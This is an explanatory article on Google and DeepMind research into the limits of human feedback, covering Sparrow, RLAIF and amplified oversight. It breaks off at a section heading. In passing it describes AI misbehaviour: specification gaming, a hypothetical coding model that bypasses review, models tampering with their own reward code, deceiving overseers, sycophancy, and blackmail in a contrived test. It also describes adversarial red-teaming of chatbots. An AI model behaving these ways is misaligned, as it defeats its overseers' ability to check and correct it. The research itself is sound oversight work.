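# Google and DeepMind on the limits of human feedback: Sparrow, RLAIF and amplified oversight

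## How human ratings train a model, and where Google says they fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several training stages, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside newer training on problems whose answers a program can check.

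The weak point is the human judgements. The raters paid to make them can be careless or biased and are expensive, and some answers are too difficult for them to assess. Researchers at Google and at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, have tried three remedies. For Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot, they split the judgement into written rules. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to do the judging. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge what they could not judge well alone.

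### From text prediction to a trained chatbot

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across a huge body of text. Such a model continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and facts about the Gregorian calendar. The output of Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, contains only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

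The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. This teaches the question-and-answer format, but good written answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

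Developers collect comparisons by showing a rater a prompt with two answers and asking which is better. Some interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer it, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a choice of A or B before training on it.

The comparisons then go into a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final output layer with a part that returns a single number. To connect scores with choices they borrow a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the two answers have scores rA and rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is

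P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include truth, so the winning answer in a pair may be false if the raters liked it better than the alternative.

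Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them without needing a human rater, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments, a policy optimized too heavily for the score will learn to produce answers that score higher than raters would rate them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves further from the SFT model.

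Training on human ratings can reinforce the raters' mistakes. Suppose the model can answer a question briefly and correctly or at length and wrongly, and raters choose the long wrong answer 60% of the time. The reward model fits those choices best when 1/(1 + e^−gap) equals 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. Training then pushes the policy towards that answer.

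How strongly training favours the higher-scoring answer depends on β, the weight of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy that maximises reward minus penalty. It multiplies the probability the SFT model gave each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the SFT model gave the two answers equally often, then with β at 1 the ideal policy gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. Real training may not reach that optimum, but it moves towards it, so a mild preference among raters can make the chatbot give the wrong answer almost every time.

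Hiring more raters of the same kind would only measure the 60% more precisely. Random carelessness does less damage than errors that consistently favor the wrong answer. If distracted raters had still picked the right answer 60% of the time, the gap would have been just as small, but training would have amplified the right answer.

### Error, cost and difficulty

Raters make mistakes, and they also disagree for good reasons. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". Standard RLHF doesn't account for this heterogeneity because, according to *BA-DPO* (2026), it treats every rater as a sample from one underlying set of preferences. If half the raters prefer blunt answers and half prefer warm ones, the reward model learns to score the two equally, which matches neither group's preferences.

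Length is the best-studied leaning error, and it can look tiny in the raw data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected 940, a difference of under 2%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which gathers the published evidence, cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length, as the arithmetic above suggests it would.

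Developers know that reward models can favor long answers and have partly corrected this, sometimes overcorrecting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, making the answers longer or shorter without changing whether they were correct. An older model rewarded padding, while some of the best current ones marked long answers down. Two methods of removing length bias that *Reward Bias Substitution* discusses made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

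Human ratings are also expensive, and would be even if raters never made a mistake. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data supplier might cost $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches. Comparisons also work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a dataset becomes less useful as the model changes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) begins its case for AI judges with the expense of good human ones.

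Despite the expense, each comparison gives the reward model at most one bit of information, A or B. That limit is the same whether a lawyer spends a week comparing two contracts or someone glances at two jokes.

Raters cannot judge some answers at all. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, write that people find it increasingly hard to verify the output of AI systems as those systems take on more complex tasks. A bigger budget can reduce error by paying for second opinions and more careful raters, but it does not help if nobody available can tell the good answer from the bad one. In practice, the line between answers that are too expensive to judge and answers nobody can judge is blurry. Expert lawyers could check a contract of several thousand pages given enough time, but it would be prohibitively expensive. It may be impossible for any human judge to tell from the board alone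 whether a strange move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is brilliant.

### Google DeepMind's diagnosis

That last kind of difficulty motivates *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of its starting assumptions, called "no human ceiling", is that AI will keep improving at a task after it equals the best human.

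Three reasons suggest that AI progress will not stop at the human level. First, AI already outperforms people at several tasks. In chess, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024 against a human record of 2882, which implies an expected score of 98.8% for the program. Second, AI systems are becoming more general, so they should outperform people at more tasks. Third, Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why progress should halt at the human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

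The paper concludes from this that, for sufficiently powerful systems, oversight cannot rest on people alone and must draw on AI. Some superhuman work is still easy to supervise, such as chess, where anyone can see who won. The paper says that where a program can verify the result, developers can train on that signal directly. The assumption matters for work such as legal drafting, strategic advice or research plans, where a person's opinion of the output is the only measure. The paper does not claim that RLHF has already failed. It describes a range of possibilities, from present methods largely sufficing to nobody being able to oversee a superhuman system effectively, and argues for caution because nobody knows where in that range the truth lies.

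They offer three possible explanations for the bias toward long answers. Raters may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, and the reward model learns to favor length instead of information. Raters may simply like long answers. Or they may be tired, or unable to assess the content, and fall back on the rule that longer is better. If the last explanation is right, the bias should get worse as answers become harder to assess, which is happening as AI advances.

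Raters may also reward answers that match their own opinions. Shah and colleagues suggest this, without claiming to have shown it, as a possible effect of what psychologists call egocentric bias, the tendency to take one's own beliefs as the standard. Rewarding such answers makes a chatbot sycophantic. In one study they cite, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated view of it 80% of the time. A more alarming case came in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that it told a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful", and notes that preference data which puts support ahead of accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

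Biases of this kind would persist even if people had a good deal of help. An AI assistant can break a hard question into easier ones, but people can be systematically wrong about easy questions too. For that case, the paper suggests modeling the biases and correcting for them, which it calls ambitious.

### What better feedback would leave unsolved

Even perfect judgements would solve only part of the problem of misalignment, which Shah and colleagues trace to two sources. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a bias the system could not put into words.

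Specification gaming occurs when the training signal is flawed and the model scores well by exploiting the flaw. The long wrong answer that raters preferred is a simple example. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the signal is correct on every training example, but the model learns a different goal that also fits those examples and pursues it when the situation changes.

A slightly extended version of one of the paper's scenarios shows the difference between the two. A model writes software, human programmers review its changes, and it earns a reward for each change that goes live. If the reviewers miss subtle bugs, the model is rewarded for code that merely looks sound. This is specification gaming, and more careful reviewers would stop rewarding it. If the reviewers miss nothing, "write good code" and "get changes accepted" earn the same reward on every example, so the developers can't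 tell from the training data which goal the model has learned. The model's goal becomes clear only later, when the developers give it more permissions and it finds a way to put changes live without review.

Amplified oversight therefore targets specification gaming. For goal misgeneralisation, the paper proposes training on a wider range of situations, including some chosen to provoke failure, and monitoring and restricting the system in case that training falls short. Good feedback alone is not enough to address goal misgeneralisation, but it is still needed to judge the model's behaviour in the added situations.

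Specification gaming, the problem that arises from flawed feedback, is better documented than goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues call it very common and hard to avoid. They also had examples of goal misgeneralisation, but none in which it had produced an undesirable long-term goal, and they rated that outcome anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. The two problems can combine. In an experiment they cite, models trained in settings that rewarded flattery and other minor gaming occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward. Shah and colleagues worry most about a capable system that deliberately deceives its overseers in pursuit of its own long-term goal, which would require both problems.

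### Who did the work, and when

Sparrow, RLAIF and amplified oversight are separate pieces of work, not three phases of one plan. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014 (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023), but DeepMind worked separately from Google's other AI researchers for years afterwards. The 2025 paper cites the Sparrow work only as one example of RLHF.

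- September 2022: DeepMind published its work on Sparrow as *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).
- April 2023: Google DeepMind (2023) announced its own formation. The merger joined DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research, as Alba and Love (2023) reported.
- September 2023: Lee and colleagues, a group at Google, posted their comparison of AI and human feedback.
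- April 2025: Google DeepMind published the safety plan by Shah and colleagues, with amplified oversight as a main part of its training programme.
- July 2026: Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommended that plan as the best account of their team's overall vision.

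## Sparrow: asking raters about one rule at a time

DeepMind built Sparrow in 2022 partly to find out whether raters give better feedback when they answer narrower questions. In ordinary RLHF, a rater may reject an answer because it is rude, false or dull, but the reward model is trained only on which answer the rater preferred. In the Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) kept the comparison to measure helpfulness, but for harm they asked raters about one written rule at a time.

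### The design

Sparrow is based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, drawing on earlier studies of harmful language and on expert advice. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) gives examples such as "don't make threatening statements" and "Do not pretend to have a human identity". Other rules deal with stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice.

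Raters had two jobs. One was to choose the reply they liked most from several possible replies to the same message. The other was to try to trick the chatbot into breaking one rule they were given, then judge whether it had. Violations are rare in ordinary conversation, so these attacks produced examples that the researchers would otherwise have struggled to collect.

Glaese and colleagues used the two kinds of judgement to train two reward models. The preference model scores how much raters would like a reply. The rule model, which they call rule-conditional, takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates how likely it is that the chatbot has broken that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle the whole list, and examples of insults can help it recognise hateful remarks.

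False answers needed different treatment, because even experts struggle to check a chatbot's facts. The researchers let Sparrow search Google and show a passage from a web page beside its answer. Raters could then judge from the screen alone whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it. An answer can pass both tests and still be false if the web page is wrong. The comparisons included answers with and without evidence, so the preference model also learned when evidence was worth showing.

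To reply to a user, Sparrow generates several candidates, and a formula combines the two models' scores to choose among them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − m)) × (s1 × s2 × … × sn)^(1/n)

Here r is the candidate's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each s is the estimated probability that the candidate obeys one of the n rules. The first part uses the Bradley-Terry formula again to give the chance that a rater would prefer this candidate to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which drops further than an ordinary average when one score is low.

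Suppose there are only two rules. A candidate with a preference score 1 above average gets 0.73 for the first part. If its rule scores are 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, and its total is about 0.44. A candidate with an average preference score gets 0.5 for the first part. If it scores 0.95 on both rules, its total is about 0.48. Sparrow shows the second candidate, although raters would probably like the first one better.

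However, each rule counts for less as the list grows. If all 23 rules had equal weight, a candidate with perfect scores on 22 of them and 0.01 on the last would have a geometric mean of 0.82. With a preference score only half a point above average, its combined score would be 0.51, slightly higher than that of an average reply that breaks no rules.

Reranking only chooses among replies the model has already written, so the researchers also used both reward models in reinforcement learning to make the model less likely to write rule-breaking replies. Raters kept talking to the updated versions and trying to make them break the rules, and the researchers added these new judgements to the training data.

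### What the experiments found

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reports that the baseline, Chinchilla prompted to act as a chatbot but without Sparrow's training, broke the rules roughly three times as often. DeepMind recruited the raters through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them to take part, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how Sparrow would have held up against skilled attackers with weeks to practise.

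On factual questions, raters judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind called this a big improvement over its baseline models, though Sparrow still sometimes invented facts or went off topic. Raters also preferred Sparrow's replies to the baselines' more often than not, so it had not become safer simply by being less useful.

Those results come from the whole system, which combines rules, web evidence, reranking and reinforcement learning. To find out what the specific rules contributed, Glaese and colleagues compared them with a single general rule against harm. Raters agreed with one another more when they judged specific rules (0.53) than when they judged the general rule (0.37), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

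The specific judgements also produced better classifiers. The researchers measured these by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless reply. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier for specific rules reached 0.85 and the one for the general rule 0.77. With half the training data the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so specific rules with half the data did better than the general rule with all of it. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a developer who pays for every judgement.

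The specific rules missed some harms, which raters found in at least 19 conversations while probing the general rule. Raters may agree about whether a chatbot claimed to be human because the question is easy, but their agreement doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to ask about. It is therefore still worth asking a vague question now and then, if only to find out which rules are missing.

### Where the rules failed

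Training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too few examples of violations for some of these rules. They also suggest that, for some rules, raters found it hard to distinguish precisely between discussing a subject and breaking the rule, as when a user asks what a stereotype is.

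Their remaining explanation is that raters' rewards for supported answers, which were meant to make Sparrow more accurate, may have worked against the rules. Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to back up medical advice, and sometimes a disreputable one to back up a stereotype. More examples could fix a shortage of data, but would not by themselves remove this conflict.

Stereotyping also got worse on two standard tests after reinforcement learning. Winogender tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about occupations to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Sparrow's bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias. BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups, and the text doesn't always give enough information to answer them. For example, a passage might mention only that a grandfather and his grandson were booking a taxi by phone, and the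 question is which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. On such questions the bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Much of the increase seems to have come from the trained model being less likely to answer that it didn't know.

Sparrow's rules were poorly suited to catching stereotypes that show up only across many answers, because raters applied the rules to one conversation at a time. If a hundred users ask for a story about a surgeon and every surgeon is a man, the chatbot is repeating a stereotype, but each rater has seen only one story, which breaks no rule. More careful raters would not solve this, because someone has to compare many answers at once to see the pattern.

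### Who writes the rules, and who can apply them

Glaese and colleagues limit their claims to harms that raters can detect "without significant help". Most people can recognise an insult, but few would notice a slightly wrong dose in a paragraph about medicine. Even the researchers found some cases difficult, and they describe correcting one another's judgements. They conclude that raters will need discussion for hard cases, and perhaps debate, in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers before a judge.

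Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, made a similar point in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. Irving said that some harmful replies look harmless and some acceptable ones look bad at first, so raters need new information to judge them.

It was also unclear who should choose the rules. DeepMind called its own list preliminary and wanted advice from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists, and a wide range of users and affected groups. Irving told VentureBeat, "It can't just be DeepMind researchers deciding what the rules are, obviously". He didn't explain how to settle disagreements among these groups, and neither did DeepMind in its announcement.

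Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health and a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, doubted that fixed rules would work at scale. People differ about what is offensive, standards change, and a rule that is right in most cases may fail in a rare, sensitive one. Zuccarelli would prefer a system that learns its rules and updates them automatically. That would save some of the work of writing rules, but they would still come from people's judgements, and outsiders would find them harder to inspect than a written list.

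Irving expected the list to grow much longer, with a few high-level rules at the top and detailed guidance on particular cases below. The rule model could handle a longer list because it takes each rule as text input. The reranking formula would have needed to change, because every added rule would make a single serious violation count for less.

### What became of Sparrow

DeepMind did not release Sparrow with the paper. Irving explained that it still had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Time in January 2023 that the company was considering a "private beta" that year and was taking its time to work on features such as citing sources. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still described a wider release as planned for 2023, but Sparrow never became a public product. Later in March,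 Google launched a different chatbot, Bard, based on its LaMDA model, and renamed the chatbot Gemini in 2024.

Google kept using written principles in training. Its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes giving a language model versions of the company's content policy and having it revise answers and choose between them. By 2026, Google DeepMind researchers were also trying to teach principles before any reinforcement learning, through the examples a model imitates.

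They had evidence that this earlier stage mattered more. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at a programming task, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. This surprised the researchers, who limit the finding to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions.

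Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent bad behaviour, and considers seven possible reasons. The behaviours it examines include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The team also tried adding good examples. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* starts from a written list of traits that Gemini should have. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented situations in which a trait would matter and wrote answers under instructions that included the trait. It then revised the answers, and an automated check discarded the unrealistic ones. The researchers removed the instructions before training Gemini 3 Flash on the answers, so that it would learn to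 show the trait without being told to. They also generated imitation Reddit threads, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini already had these traits, and trained some models on them before the chat examples.

They tested the models in situations quite unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist and another AI played a client who tried to get it to agree with their delusions. The chat examples improved behaviour on all four safety tests, though some of the improvements were mild. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the chat examples, and general abilities stayed about the same. The team also tried a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the results were no better overall and the training was harder to keep stable.

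Early models trained on the documents could list the desired traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh one trait against another and when not to follow one, which is close to the detailed guidance Irving had wanted for Sparrow. The researchers suspect that these explanations helped, though they did not test them separately.

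They also ran into the problem that had hidden Sparrow's stereotypes. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, they wrote examples in which it did so. Each example was reasonable on its own, but there were too many of them, and the model began asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team now has a language model read batches of examples together and list recurring patterns, then counts how often each one appears across a larger sample.

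*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post about this kind of training in general, speculates that capable models may recognise the documents as fabrications, since nothing else in their training data refers to them, and may come to distrust the developers who wrote them. None of Google DeepMind's four safety tests measures whether a model trusts its developers, so they would not settle whether this happens.

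The experiment on Gemini 3 Flash was research, but Shah and Farquhar describe it as part of a change in approach. Their team used to avoid problems specific to current Gemini models because these problems took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now thinks methods that work on today's models have a good chance of working on later systems that speed up AI research, and it works with the Gemini teams to put these methods into production.

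## RLAIF: replacing human raters with a language model

Sparrow needed people for every judgement. Lee and colleagues, at Google, wanted to know whether a language model could do the judging instead. The idea came from Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In that method, a chatbot revises its own answers, and a reward model then learns from a mixture of human and AI preferences. The resulting chatbot beat one trained only with SFT, but the mixture made it impossible to tell how good the AI preferences were. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI preferences directly in a paper posted in September 2023 and published in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

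### How the AI labeler works

The experiments covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully and replying harmlessly. Each task had a public dataset of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. The researchers had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, judge the same pairs. They then trained one copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, on the AI judgments and another copy on the human ones.

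The labeler's prompt begins with instructions, which can be a single sentence or detailed guidance like that given to human raters. The text and two candidate answers follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so the natural continuation is "1" or "2". The researchers took the probability the model assigned to each digit and rescaled the two to sum to one. The resulting labels distinguish a clear winner (0.95 to 0.05) from a near tie (0.55 to 0.45), a difference that is lost when a human rater just picks one answer.

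Language models often favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a labeler gives 0.8 to whichever answer comes first, answer A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. These average to 0.5, so the bias produces a tie instead of a false preference.

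The labeler's verdicts usually matched human judgments more often when it wrote out its reasoning first. On summaries, reasoning and detailed instructions together raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

After that, training works as it does in RLHF and has the same weakness. The reward model was trained only on answers from before reinforcement learning, so it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change.

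Direct RLAIF avoids the problem by dropping the reward model. The labeler instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The answer's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each one. If the labeler gives a probability of 0.5 to a 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9, the score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.7. The researchers rescale this score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. Because the labeler has to run on every answer the policy writes, they used Extra-Small as the labeler to save computing.

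### What human evaluators preferred

People then ranked the trained models' outputs, except in the harmlessness task, where they marked each reply as harmless or harmful. Summaries from the two trained models were about a fifth longer than those from the SFT model, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the results for summaries of equal length.

| Human evaluation | As measured | Adjusted for length |
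|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

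The differences between AI and human labels on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant. AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, but that measure doesn't account for usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would presumably score very well.

The researchers acknowledge that their adjustment for length is rough, but it removes more than half of RLAIF's lead over SFT on summaries. RLHF's lead shrinks by about as much, so using AI labels did not solve the length problem. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method meaningfully improved on SFT after correcting for length.

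Even low-quality labels were useful for training. Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet evaluators preferred the model trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time. This fits the earlier point that random errors do less damage than consistent ones.

Direct RLAIF with Extra-Small as the labeler did even better, winning 74% of comparisons against SFT. On the helpfulness task, the labeler and the policy started as the same model, and evaluators preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. The model could apparently identify better answers than the ones it usually wrote.

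Larger labelers agreed with people more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Small agreed with human raters on 73.8% of pairs and PaLM 2 Large on 78.0%. Human raters agreed with one another at a similar rate, 73–77%, in the same dataset. The comparison somewhat favors PaLM 2 Large, because the researchers tested the labelers only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and those are probably easier.

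### A cheaper judge for tasks people can judge

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The AI estimate includes running each comparison twice, while the human estimate leaves out the cost of training raters or hiring experts. By 2026, the gap had grown to more than a hundredfold, according to Lambert's estimates.

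The experiment therefore addresses the complaint that human feedback costs too much, but it does little to address the problem of answers that people cannot judge. Anyone can read a Reddit post and judge whether a summary is fair, and the researchers relied on such judgments to show that the AI labels had worked. If no human evaluator could tell a sound legal argument from an unsound one, a 50% win rate might mean that the two models were equally good or that the evaluators were guessing.

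Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help either. When the researchers trained a reward model on both kinds for the summary task, the policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% using human labels alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggested other ways to combine the labels, such as training on AI labels first and then refining with human ones. Google DeepMind later tried using confidence to choose between human and AI ratings, which the next section covers.

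Lee and colleagues would keep trained human experts as the "gold standard" in medicine, law and employment, because an AI labeler's biases can pass into its labels and training can then amplify them. Averaging the labeler's preferences over both orders of the answers cancels a preference for the first answer, but not one for confident prose or a particular political view. A single model applies the same biases throughout the dataset, while those of a varied group of raters may partly cancel out.

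### Could the model have just imitated the judge?

People find comparing answers easier than writing them, but an AI judge can write a good answer itself. For the AI, comparing may take more compute, since the prompt has to contain both answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether a model improves more from a strong model's feedback or from imitating that model's answers.

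The researchers took prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the usual method, GPT-3.5 writes the example answers for SFT and the stronger GPT-4 supplies the feedback. They used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for feedback. In the alternative method, GPT-4 wrote answers to all the prompts and the models were trained only to imitate them. GPT-4 then judged every trained model on 805 instructions, comparing its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

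Feedback from GPT-4 improved most of the models, often by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every base model. Once GPT-4 had written the example answers, its feedback added little or nothing. Experiments with Anthropic's Claude as teacher and judge gave much the same result. This is surprising because the test favored feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers.

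The gains also depended heavily on the base model. After training on AI feedback, Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons and Llama 7B only 45.0%. Training each model on preferences between the other's answers changed these figures by less than three points, so poor training pairs were not the main cause of Llama's weak result.

A small simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why imitation can work better than feedback. It had 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers ranked around the 40th. Feedback on the student's own answers improved the student, but less than copying the teacher did, because the student produced too few excellent answers to reinforce.

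The objection applies to some of Google's results. The SFT model learned to summarize from summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those 79% of the time. A small model that imitated PaLM 2 Large's summaries might have done just as well. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and the conference version of their paper doesn't cite the critique. It does contain a partial answer, because a model that improved on helpfulness by using its own scores had no stronger teacher to imitate.

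The comparison between human and AI labels also holds, since both models started from the same SFT model. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, because people asked to write example answers often write poor ones. They also think AI feedback could work well if the labels are accurate and some of the answers being compared are good.

### AI feedback in Gemini

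Google's own models now learn from both human and AI judgements. *Gemma* (early 2024), the technical report on a family of open models built from Gemini research, describes a reward model trained on human preferences, "similarly to Gemini". The developers also used an AI rater to compare Gemma's answers with those of baseline models, which helped them choose training settings and guard against a policy that exploited the reward.

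By mid-2025, Google was using an AI judge to supply part of the reward in training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that model family, describes "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", in which part of the reward comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons and part from the Critic, a language model that grades answers against written rubrics. The Critic works much like direct RLAIF because it needs no preference data of its own. Its rubrics do a similar job to Sparrow's rules, and developers can rewrite a rubric without paying anyone to label more answers.

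Google also uses AI judgement at other stages. When a Gemini model breaks a safety policy or refuses a reasonable request, the developers correct its example answers with a method "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" and with human help. They also have some Gemini models attack the model under test while others judge the results, which yields thousands of useful examples an hour. In these tests, the rate of dangerous-content violations fell from 38.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attackers and judges may share blind spots because they are all Gemini models. Google also uses human attackers and outside testers. The automated judges make mistakes too. When people at Google checked apparent safety regressions, nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

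Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) still lists human and critic feedback among its safety measures and human preferences among its training data. Neither document gives the weight of each in the reward. Later cards are less informative. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, refers readers to an earlier card for the training data and does not describe the reward.

How much this feedback contributes to safety is uncertain, because Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only SFT behaved much like the finished versions, as described in the last section. Those tests included moral dilemmas, and AI judges scored most of them. The researchers warn that many of the problems these judges flagged in real users' conversations were probably false positives.

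One reader of the post suggested that the result might instead mean that Google's reinforcement learning for safety is weak, or that the tests miss the properties it affects. Another asked how a model with only pretraining would score. Without that score, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour comes from SFT.

Even if reinforcement learning adds little directly, AI feedback may have shaped the models through their supervised fine-tuning data, because other models write many of the example answers. In a follow-up on why filtering fails, Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These habits largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own training data, where two other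 models had written them.

The researchers could remove either habit by replacing Gemini's answers on a small share of the prompts, those involving dates for one habit and role-play for the other. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. They also conclude that once a teacher model has acquired a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, later models can pick it up more easily from its answers. A bias that an AI judge introduces into one model could spread to its successors in the same way, even if the judge isn't used to train them.

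## Amplified oversight: using AI to help people judge AI

Amplified oversight is meant for answers that people cannot assess unaided, whereas they could check the results of RLAIF themselves. A person still judges the answer, and AI systems look for the information that person needs.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to keep improving after it passes the best humans. Their target is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. The target applies to one answer at a time, so other methods are needed to address goal misgeneralisation.

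### From ratings to debate

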